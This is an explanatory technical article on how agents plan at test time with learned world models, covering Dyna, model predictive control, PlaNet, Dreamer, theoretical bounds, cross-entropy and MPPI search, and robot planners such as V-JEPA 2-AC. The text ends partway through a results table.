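# Planning at test time with learned world models

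## World models and two ways of using them

A world model is a learned model that predicts what is likely to happen next, given the present situation and a possible action. An agent can look several steps ahead without acting by feeding each prediction back into the model. Researchers use world models in two ways. In the first, the agent practises inside the model during training and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that no longer needs the model. In the second, called planning at test time, the agent keeps using the model while it acts, comparing possible futures before choosing an action.

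### The agent's loop

An agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or software that books flights. At each step $t$ it receives an observation and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state, which produces the next observation and sometimes a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the task is going. The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the world at step $t$, and the agent rarely sees all of it. For example, a camera shows only one side of a cup. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy $\pi$ as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a distribution over actions. A reactive policy goes directly from this input to an action, without comparing predicted futures.

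The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value function $V(s)$ estimates the total discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, assuming the agent follows a particular policy, usually its current one.

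The world model $f$ takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, often along with a reward $\hat{r}_t$. Many models output a probability distribution, and the agent samples from it. In most modern systems the state is a latent state, a compact vector that a neural network computes from the agent's observations. The latent state need not match the true state of the world. In an extreme case given by Zhu, an encoder maps every history to the same constant, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless for choosing actions. Low prediction error in latent space is therefore weak evidence that a model is good for control.

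Applying $f$ again and again to a sequence of actions gives a rollout, and the number of steps the agent looks ahead is the horizon $H$. A planner can then score a candidate sequence of actions by

$$J(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k} + \gamma^H V(\hat{s}_{t+H}).$$

The sum covers the rewards that the model predicts within the horizon. The last term, the terminal value, estimates the rewards after the horizon. Without it, the planner does not account for anything after step $H$.

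### What else goes by the name

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. The current wave of work began in 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned latent model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first such system to work at scale from pixels, and describes their paper as an explicit homage to a design Schmidhuber published in 1990.

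The term has since spread well beyond agents. World Labs, a company that builds some of these systems, sorts them by output: renderers produce pixels for people to view, simulators produce a state that programs can compute on, and planners produce actions. The last label can mislead, because World Labs counts vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, among the planners. By the definitions above, such a model is a reactive policy unless it also compares predicted futures.

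Many renderers are of no use to a planner. A video generator can produce a flawless drone shot of a city and still have no input for a robot's action, such as pushing left instead of right. Zhu points out that a model that learns from video without action labels averages over whatever behaviour the videos contain, so it can't separate the consequences of one action from those of another. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, so generating plausible video is not enough. Planning requires a world model in this narrower sense. World-action models, which predict future observations and the robot's own actions together, meet this definition, though not all of them compare alternatives.

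### Planning in the background and planning on the spot

Dyna is the classic example of training inside a model. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) tested it on a navigation task. In its simplest form, a Dyna agent takes a real step, learns from the result, and updates its model. Then it takes several imagined steps. For each, it picks a state and action it has met before, looks up what the model predicts, and updates its value estimates as if the predicted result had really happened. In a standard textbook maze of 47 squares, an agent with no imagined steps needs about 25 attempts to learn a near-shortest route. With five imagined steps for every real one, it needs about five attempts, and with fifty, about three.

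The agent then chooses an action by looking up its best current estimate. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* states that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". In 1990, Sutton called this "execution-time planning", which is confusing today because a Dyna agent plans while it operates but does not plan each action before taking it. This approach is now usually called background planning.

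Model predictive control (MPC) instead uses the model to plan at test time, which textbooks call decision-time planning. It comes from control engineering, where the model was often a known set of equations. At every step, the controller searches for the action sequence with the best score over the next $H$ steps, executes only the first action, observes the result, and searches again. If the task is to reach a goal, the score can be the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. Frequent replanning limits the effect of a poor model because each new observation replaces a prediction before errors accumulate very far.

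The two kinds of planning also differ in how the model's mistakes affect the agent. In *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, Alver and Precup (2022) compared pairs of agents that differed only in how they planned. Their test-time planner uses simulated experience to pick an action and then discards that experience, so only real experience changes its value estimates. Their background planner trains its value estimates on simulated experience too. Early in learning, when the model is still bad, this training introduces errors into the estimates, and a neural network may never fully recover from them. The test-time planner also chooses poor actions at this stage, but it does better once the model has improved. Alver and Precup therefore predicted that test-time planning would do as well or better when both agents use neural networks,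 and their experiments supported the prediction. They call the experiments illustrative, and the agents had value estimates but no separate policy network, so the experiments leave out most of the systems people now build.

### PlaNet and Dreamer

The contrast is clearer between two agents that use the same kind of world model. Both come from one line of research, and Danijar Hafner is the first author of both papers.

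*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which learns to control simulated bodies from small camera images. It has no policy network or value function and chooses every action by MPC in latent space. At each decision, it evaluates 1,000 candidate sequences of twelve actions, keeps the best 100 and samples new candidates around them, for ten rounds in total. Choosing one action therefore takes 120,000 predicted steps, which is practical only because the model does not have to generate images. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet performed nearly as well on most of six tasks as D4PG, a strong agent with no world model, did after 100,000.

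A year later, *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which kept PlaNet's world model and removed the search. Training starts from latent states the agent has visited and rolls the model forward fifteen steps, with the policy choosing the actions. A value network estimates the rewards beyond the fifteenth step. The target for each imagined state combines several estimates, which add up predicted rewards over one or more steps before relying on the value network. Because the model, the policy and the value function are all neural networks, the algorithm can compute how a small change in each action would alter these targets, and it adjusts the policy to increase them. To choose an action, Dreamer encodes what it has observed and runs the policy once.

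After five million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points across 20 control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. Dreamer took about 3 hours to train per million steps, and PlaNet took 11.

Dreamer's advantage over PlaNet doesn't show that planning is the weaker method, because Dreamer has a value function and PlaNet has none. Hafner and colleagues also trained a policy in imagination without a value function. Like PlaNet, it was short-sighted and succeeded only on tasks such as walking, where good actions are rewarded quickly. Much of the gap on the harder tasks therefore seems to come from the missing terminal value. A planner can use one too, and the PlaNet paper had already suggested adding it.

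The rerun of PlaNet for the comparison with Dreamer may also have lowered PlaNet's performance. The original agent repeated each action for two to eight frames depending on the task, and the PlaNet paper listed this setting among the important ones. The Dreamer team fixed it at two for every task. On cartpole, where the original value was eight, a twelve-step plan would then cover 24 frames instead of 96.

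A control experiment in the PlaNet paper supports the same conclusion. Hafner and colleagues ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned model, which made every prediction correct. On the finger-spinning task it scored 825, while D4PG's reactive policy reached 985. On the cheetah-running task it scored 656, and PlaNet with its learned model scored 662, so better predictions would hardly have helped there. A short search that doesn't account for what happens past its horizon is limited even when its predictions are perfect.

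### The Dreamer line since then, and the hybrids

Later versions of Dreamer have kept the policy and enlarged the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learns the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It first learns to predict the video, then learns to copy the players' actions, and finally improves on them by reinforcement learning inside the model. The researchers tested whether it could obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, making it the first agent to do so from recorded data alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy that the researchers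 built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and trained to imitate the players.

Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its last training phase is more informative. Before that phase, it is a policy that imitates humans using the world model's internal representations. Practicing inside the model then helped it reach the milestones more often and faster, with larger gains on harder milestones. This improvement came from background planning and required no new data from the world.

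The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in an updated passage on Dreamer 4, notes that the stronger model is slower to sample from. It generates about 21 frames a second on one high-end graphics processor, roughly the speed of the game itself. At that rate, making PlaNet's 120,000 predictions one after another would take more than an hour and a half for a single action. Running them in parallel would be much faster, but a search on PlaNet's scale would still be far from practical at game speed.

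Two recent papers build on the earlier Dreamers. *NashDreamer* (2026) extends the approach to two-player games with hidden information. Its model must generate each player's observations at every imagined step, because what each player knows about the game depends on them. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) describes HYLI, an agent for tasks in which each action combines a discrete choice with continuous settings. During training, HYLI takes one model step for each available discrete choice from every imagined state and compares the resulting values. Once deployed, it does no lookahead and chooses each action with a single pass through the policy network, which the lookahead helped train.

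Other systems combine the two approaches. *Dream-MPC* (2026) puts a planner back into Dreamer. It rolls out candidate trajectories in the learned model, scores them with the same blend of predicted rewards and values that Dreamer uses in training, and improves the actions by following gradients. MuZero, a game-playing agent, combines a learned latent model and value function with tree search. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses one pretrained model twice, first for MPC towards a goal image and then as the starting point for a policy that predicts actions and future visual representations together.

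Searching while acting would add nothing to these hybrids if training were perfect. Alver and Precup prove a version of this for small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for every state. If each agent's model is good enough that the best behaviour in the model is also the best behaviour in the world, the agent that plans as it acts and the agent that planned in the background earn the same reward. With large neural networks and limited data, neither the model nor the policy becomes that good. Searching at the moment of action might then recover some of what training missed, or it might only introduce new mistakes caused by errors in the model. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what planning with a learned model while acting adds to the trained policy.

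## Why an agent might plan when it acts

Four main arguments support searching when an agent acts. Goals can change after training, a search can focus on the agent's current state, a world's rules can be simpler than good behaviour in it, and looking ahead makes the agent less dependent on its value function. Each argument assumes something that is not always true.

### A new goal needs only a new cost

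In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for an agent with two ways of acting. VentureBeat describes Mode 1 as a fast, reflexive mode that links perception directly to action, and Mode 2 as a slower one that uses the world model. Mode 1 is a reactive policy, and Mode 2 is planning at test time.

In Mode 2 the goal is a cost function, a formula that gives lower numbers to better predicted futures. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun's April 2026 slides, published by French Tech Journal (2026), add "guardrail objectives" that impose safety constraints on the search. A separate module, the configurator, sets up the cost and the other parts of the system for each task, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The world model can stay the same when the task changes, because the way a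 cup slides across a table doesn't depend on where anyone wants it to go.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan, LeCun and colleagues, 2024) argues that a world model should learn from existing recordings, let the agent optimise its behaviour at test time, and serve any task, so its training should not use task-specific rewards. The paper's own model passes camera images through a general-purpose vision network and learns to predict how the resulting latent state changes with each action. The user sets the goal with a picture, and nobody has to write a reward function or demonstrate the task. The agent plans by choosing actions that minimise $\|\hat{z}_T - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of the goal picture.

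Constraints can be added to the search in the same way. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) introduces a planner called LOOP, including a version that limits predicted safety costs. This version learns several world models and accepts a plan only if the highest total cost that any of them predicts is under the limit. It learned to drift a simulated radio-controlled car around a circle with fewer violations during training than the other methods tested. But the limit applied from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show that an already trained agent can take on a new constraint.

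A policy can also take the goal as an input. Researchers train such goal-conditioned policies on many goals, so a new goal that resembles the old ones requires no retraining. Planning then has an advantage mainly for goals and constraints that nobody anticipated, and it needs a model that is accurate in the situations the agent encounters while pursuing them. Zhou and colleagues accept that a model trained on recordings is independent of the task only if the recordings cover the environment well enough.

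Planners that use a terminal value also have a problem when the task changes. The value function estimates future reward for a particular task, so it is wrong for a new one and must be retrained or dropped. PlaNet's results suggest that planning without a value function can hurt performance.

### Working on one state at a time

A reactive policy must be trained in advance to handle every situation the agent might meet. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a policy can succeed only in situations similar to those in its training, and that learning solutions to all possible tasks beforehand is neither feasible nor efficient. An agent that plans can spend all its computation on finding a good action for its current state, because that is the only action it needs.

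In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them. A policy has to play well on every arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, while a search only has to deal with the current one. The search can try pushes in the model, including ones that would leave a box permanently stuck in a corner, and keep only a sequence that works.

A planner needs broad training just as a policy does, because its world model is also a neural network that has to generalise to the present state. This argument for planning therefore holds only if predictions generalise better than actions do. That is plausible for predicting how objects move, since the same physics applies in every room, but less obvious for predicting how a customer will answer an email. Experiments that train planners and policies on the same data can test this directly.

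Planning also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon and the planner has to search again at every step. A policy does most of its computation once, during training.

### Simple dynamics, complicated behaviour

In some worlds the rules are easy to learn and the best behaviour is very hard to write down. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct one with a single number $s$ between 0 and 1 as its state and two possible actions. Let $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter after discounting. The two actions lead to

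$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = (2s + 2^{-N}) \bmod 1,$$

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever $s$ is at least one half, less a small charge for choosing action 1.

It helps to write $s$ in binary. Doubling $s$ shifts its digits one place to the left, and taking the result mod 1 drops the digit that crosses the point. The reward, apart from the charge, is the first digit. Action 1 also adds a 1 in place $N$. With $N = 4$ and $s = 0.01100$, action 0 leads to $0.1100$ and action 1 leads to $0.1101$. The extra 1 then moves left one place per step and earns a reward when it reaches the front three steps later. The best policy therefore depends on digit $N+1$, which is about to move into place $N$. If that digit is 0, the agent should choose action 1 to turn it into a 1. If it is already a 1, the agent should choose action 0.

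This rule is easy to state in terms of digits but complicated as a function of $s$. Digit $N+1$ changes each time $s$ increases by $2^{-(N+1)}$, so the best action alternates across $2^{N+1}$ intervals. There are 2,048 intervals at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. In both cases, the dynamics for each action consist of at most three straight lines, while the optimal value function is a fractal.

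Common neural networks compute piecewise linear functions, and a network with one hidden layer of $d$ units can produce at most $d+1$ pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that for such a policy to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward, it needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $N$. A network of fixed depth would therefore have to be exponentially wide to reach that reward, however much data it trained on.

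If the agent plans by looking $k$ steps ahead with a correct model, a value function with $2^{N-k+1}$ pieces is enough for optimal behaviour, so each step of lookahead halves the number of pieces needed. At $\gamma = 0.9$, four steps reduce it from 2,048 to 128. However, a planner that tries every action sequence has to examine about $2^k$ of them, so looking further ahead allows a smaller network but takes more computation per decision.

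To see whether such worlds arise without careful design, the researchers generated 1,000 at random, with dynamics of at most four pieces per action. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When the generator made the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. The researchers then trained DQN, a standard method for learning action values, on one world whose optimal policy had 765 pieces. Even with up to 16,384 hidden units, DQN never came close to the best reward, and neither did two methods that train a policy inside a learned model. Adding three steps of planning to DQN brought it close to the best reward. A network with 16,384 units can represent 765 pieces, so the difficulty of training probably explains part of DQN's failure.

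The best objection comes from the same paper, in which Dong and colleagues looked for realistic tasks where a large network could not represent a good value function and found none. They tried a simulated humanoid with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, and several sets of benchmark tasks. Given enough experience, a model-free algorithm called SAC matched the best known performance on these tasks with ordinary networks. Planning on top of SAC made learning faster but did not improve final performance once SAC had converged.

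The policy can also be simpler than the dynamics. A driving agent's camera might film leaves blowing beside the road, which are very hard to predict but irrelevant to steering.

### Looking past a flawed value function

An agent that chooses actions by their estimated values is exposed to every error in those estimates. Looking $H$ steps ahead reduces their weight to $\gamma^H$. Sikchi and colleagues calculated how much this helps when both the model and the value function are wrong. Let $J^*$ be the expected reward of the best possible policy and $J_H$ that of the planner. Then

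$$J^* - J_H \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v\right],$$

$$C = \epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\right).$$

- $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error of the value function in any state.
- $\epsilon_p$ is the search error, meaning how far the chosen plan falls short of the best plan in the model.
- $\epsilon_m$ is the largest one-step error of the model, measured as the share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states.
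- $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value estimate.

$C$ accounts for model error. Its first part contains the factor $t$ because one-step errors accumulate, so after $t$ steps the model may have misplaced up to $t\epsilon_m$ of the probability. The second part arises because the planner applies its value function to a predicted state, which may be wrong. The fraction in front of the bracket adds up the losses from successive plans.

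Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards are at most 1 and values are at most 10. Moving from $H = 1$ to $H = 10$ cuts the weight $\gamma^H$ on value error from 0.9 to about 0.35 and raises $C$ from $9\epsilon_m$ to $58.6\epsilon_m$. The fraction in front also shrinks, from 20 to about 3.1. As a result, the total contribution of model error is $180\epsilon_m$ at both horizons, while that of value error falls from $18\epsilon_v$ to $1.07\epsilon_v$.

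The proof covers only agents that carry out all $H$ steps of each plan before making another, so an agent with a ten-step horizon plans a tenth as often as one with a one-step horizon. It does not cover MPC, which replans after every step. A longer horizon may therefore have drawbacks in MPC, even though the proof seems to show none.

The bound is more useful for comparing the planner with an agent that picks actions by estimated value and makes no model errors. That agent loses at most $18\epsilon_v$, which is 9 of a possible 10 if the value estimates can be off by 0.5. A ten-step planner with a perfect search could lose up to $0.54 + 180\epsilon_m$. This is a better guarantee only if $\epsilon_m$ is below about 0.047, which means the model misplaces less than 5% of the probability even in its worst state.

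Many useful models fail this test. In a deterministic world, a model whose predicted position is off by a millimetre has put all the probability on the wrong state, so $\epsilon_m$ is 1. The bound explains why lookahead can help, but it is far too loose for choosing a horizon.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated robots. They took two algorithms that learn from recorded data and had the agents look ahead when they acted, using the value functions the algorithms had already learned. Average scores rose by about 16% for one algorithm and 29% for the other, but the gains varied widely. With the first algorithm and one type of recording, a hopping robot's score rose from 65.7 to 85.8, while a running robot's rose from 41.1 to 41.5.

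The value function may not match the planner's behaviour. In LOOP, the value function learns from the choices of a separate policy network, but the planner chooses differently and can reach states where the value estimates are poor. A simulated walker learned badly when the planner searched freely during training. LOOP fixed this by keeping plans close to the policy's actions. Its results are therefore evidence for improving a decent policy by searching near it, but much weaker evidence for unrestricted search.

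### Whether longer training would do as well

One objection to planning at test time is that it produces no new data. Search can only find what the model already implies, so a policy trained long enough in the same model could learn to do the same thing. Alver and Precup's proof for small problems supports this objection.

The best action may follow from an agent's model and still take a lot of work to find. The rules of a sliding-tile puzzle determine its shortest solution, but a person who knows the rules still has to look for it. Training and planning can both do this work, and training a policy to imitate a planner combines them. In practice, whether an agent needs to plan when it acts depends on whether training can do enough of the work in advance.

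The evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that planning added nothing once SAC had converged, which favours the objection. But SAC had plenty of real experience in those tests, so they are weak evidence about cases where data is scarce. Sikchi and colleagues compared LOOP with MBPO, which uses its learned model to generate extra training data for a policy. The two did about equally well on locomotion, and LOOP did much better on two manipulation tasks. Neither comparison was a direct test, which would hold one model fixed and train a policy in it until the policy stopped improving.

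Longer training helps least when the agent receives its goal after training has ended. The agent could train a new policy for that goal inside its model, but it would still be optimising its behaviour at test time.

### Planning inside a reactive network

A reactive policy might also have learned to look ahead internally, which would make the distinction between planners and reactive policies less sharp.

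Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its architecture. Their proof covers worlds with a finite number of states, fixed rules and full observability, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in sequence, including choices between alternative sequences. Its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then work out the probability $P$ of each transition with an error of at most

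$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals, only one of which it can achieve. Because the agent is competent, its choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together reveal the transition probabilities. For a transition that happens half the time, the method estimates the probability to within 0.1 if the agent has half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 subgoals.

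The researchers tested a simpler version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can behave perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the restriction to fully observed worlds.

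Richens and colleagues state that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions without planning. The theorem also implies little about a policy trained for a single task, which may need much less information about its world.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result to argue for building explicit world models for language agents. The result could equally support not building them, because if capable agents learn a world model anyway, developers may not need to build one separately.

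To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without an explicit world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The network repeats its internal computation three times before each move, and its activations form a grid that matches the board.

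The team first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate, as it should if the network was still searching. In some examples, the decoded plan began with a blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked.

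The researchers then changed the plans by altering the agent's activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and made changes that favoured the long one. When the change concerned the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When it concerned the path of a box, the change succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of cases. These experiments show that the internal plans affect what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples.

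Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. The network uses them to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can take over. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately. Strengthening the weights that extend paths also let one network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

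Sokoban is an easy environment in which to learn to plan, because its rules are deterministic and local, and the networks' grid structure suits the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Even when a network plans internally, its goal is encoded in its weights. Someone who wanted the Sokoban agent to line up the boxes along a wall, or to keep one square clear, would have no cost function to edit. Bush and colleagues redirected their agent by changing its activations, but they first had to train probes to learn which changes to make.

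## Optimising a sequence of actions inside the model

A chess planner can list the legal moves, but a robot arm's next movement is a set of real numbers, such as how far to shift the hand along each axis, so its options can't be listed. The planner instead uses numerical optimisation, keeping the world model fixed and adjusting the actions until the predicted outcome scores well. With seven numbers per action and a horizon of five actions, it adjusts 35 numbers in each search.

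### Rewards or a picture of the goal

A planner whose model predicts rewards maximises the score $J$ introduced earlier, which is the predicted rewards plus a terminal value. A planner that has only a goal image minimises the cost $C = \|\hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance from the last predicted latent state to the encoded goal.

Maximising $J$ requires rewards in the training data and a value function for the task, while minimising $C$ requires neither. But $C$ depends only on the last predicted state, so if the goal lies beyond the horizon, the planner heads for whichever reachable state looks most like the goal, even if that state is a dead end.

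### The control loop

In model predictive control, the planner can execute the first $K$ actions of an $H$-step plan before it observes the result and searches again. It can also start each new search from the unused part of the last plan, which saves computation. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a robot planner that runs 15 rounds of search for its first action and 10 for each later one.

With a small $K$, the planner corrects errors sooner but must search more often. It can also end up optimising for a step it never reaches before replanning, because it scores only the state after $H$ steps but executes fewer. Vesessook and Yang examined this mismatch in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed the problem on two standard tasks, and adding a cost at every step helped on a broader set.

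### Searching by sampling

In random shooting, the simplest search, the planner draws many action sequences at random, runs each through the model and picks the best. This quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer. If one random action in ten is good enough at each of five steps, only one sequence in 100,000 is good enough at every step.

The cross-entropy method (CEM), which Rubinstein published in 1997 and PlaNet uses for its search, draws each batch of samples based on the results of the previous one. It keeps a mean and standard deviation for every number in the plan, often starting at 0 and 1. In each round it draws candidates from Gaussians with those values, scores them in the model, and updates the means and standard deviations to match those of the best few candidates, known as elites. After the last round, the planner returns the final mean or the best sequence it has seen.

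In a small example, a point starts at $x = 0$ and moves by $x' = x + a$, with each action between −2 and 2. The goal is 3 and the horizon is 2, so a plan ends at $a_0 + a_1$, and its score is the squared distance from the goal, $(a_0 + a_1 - 3)^2$. In each round, the planner draws six candidates and keeps two, shown in bold.

| Round 1: actions | End | Cost | Round 2: actions | End | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
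| **(1.2, 0.6)** | 1.8 | 1.44 | **(1.5, 1.1)** | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| **(0.4, 1.0)** | 1.4 | 2.56 | **(1.3, 0.9)** | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| (0.1, 0.7) | 0.8 | 4.84 | (0.7, 1.0) | 1.7 | 1.69 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0.2 | 7.84 | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (−0.8, 0.9) | 0.1 | 8.41 | (0.5, 0.7) | 1.2 | 3.24 |
| (−1.1, −0.2) | −1.3 | 18.49 | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.0 | 4.00 |

The first round draws from Gaussians with mean 0 and spread 1. Its two elites have a mean of (0.8, 0.8) and spreads of 0.4 and 0.2, so the second round draws from Gaussians with those means and spreads. The second round's elites have a mean of (1.4, 1.0) and spreads of 0.1 and 0.1. The mean plan started 3 short of the goal, and the two rounds reduced the gap to 1.4 and then 0.6.

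The example also shows how CEM can stall before reaching the goal at 3. The next candidates will end near 2.4 with a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so hardly any will reach 3, and the spread will then shrink again. Real planners reduce this risk by drawing hundreds of candidates, and some set a minimum spread. MPC also helps because the agent executes only the first action, 1.4, sees that it is now at 1.4, and searches again with 1.6 left to cover.

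Fitting a separate Gaussian to each number ignores how the actions depend on each other. Any two actions that add up to 3 solve the example, so a smaller first action requires a larger second one, but separate Gaussians can't represent this. They also can't represent two good routes at once. If some elites pass to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, their mean runs into the obstacle.

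### Weighting the candidates

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Williams and colleagues proposed in 2015, replaces CEM's cut-off with weights. Every candidate $i$ contributes to the new mean according to its cost $C_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(C_i - C_{\min})/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(C_j - C_{\min})/\lambda}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)}.$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the whole action sequence of candidate $i$, $C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost in the batch, and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours low-cost candidates. If the objective is a reward, the cost is its negative.

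With $\lambda = 1$, three of the six candidates from round 1 get weights of about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.02, and the other three get almost nothing. MPPI's new mean is (0.98, 0.70), which ends at 1.68, slightly closer to the goal than CEM's 1.6. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, MPPI's new mean approaches the best candidate. When $\lambda$ is very large, MPPI weights all six almost equally, and the new mean ends near 0.5.

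### Following the gradient

Dreamer trains its policy by following gradients through the model, and a planner can improve a plan the same way. Gradient descent starts from one sequence and repeatedly shifts every action in the direction that lowers the cost. In the example, the derivative of the cost is $2(a_0 + a_1 - 3)$ for both actions. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first two updates give (0.6, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.96). Each update removes 40% of the remaining distance, so ten updates bring the plan within 0.02 of the goal.

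Gradient descent can optimise the action sequence without sampling, and its advantage over sampling should grow with the number of actions to choose. However, learned models make the optimisation landscape rough. *CEM-GD* (2021) therefore uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which relies on sampling, to find a promising sequence, then refines it with gradient descent.

### Four planners in practice

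TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) uses the reward objective, while the other three systems in the table aim for a goal image. The settings listed for DINO-WM are the ones that *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adopted from DINO-WM for its own planner.

| System | What the model predicts | Score | Candidates per round × rounds | Horizon | Executed before replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
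| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state and reward | Rewards plus terminal value | 512 × 6 | 3 steps | 1 action |
| DINO-WM | Features of each image patch | Squared distance | 300 × up to 30 | 5 blocks of 5 actions | 25 actions |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Features of each image patch | Sum of absolute differences | 800 × 10 | 1 step | 1 action |
| LeWorldModel | One vector of 192 numbers | Squared distance | 300 × up to 30 | 5 blocks of 5 actions | 25 actions |

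TD-MPC2 trains a policy and a value function alongside its world model and uses both in the search. The policy generates 24 of the 512 candidate action sequences by acting inside the model, so the search begins with some sensible plans. The planner then keeps the best 64 candidates and applies MPPI's exponential weights to them. It needs to look only three steps ahead because the value function estimates the return after that.

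Most of what makes this design work depends on rewards. Song and colleagues trained TD-MPC2's world model on recordings without rewards and used it to plan towards goals. It succeeded in an average of 17.7% of trials across five simulated tasks, compared with 62.3% for DINO-WM. The comparison fairly tests what each model learns from recordings without rewards, but it is a poor guide to how TD-MPC2 performs when rewards are available.

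**V-JEPA 2-AC** has the most direct evidence from real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on video and froze it. They then trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no rewards or task labels. Each action is a change in the hand's position, orientation and grip. The planner limits each movement to about 13 cm because larger movements are rare in the training data.

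The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a reactive policy that had trained on more than a million robot trajectories and then on the same robot dataset. Both reached a target position every time, but the planner was much better at handling most objects:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
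|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
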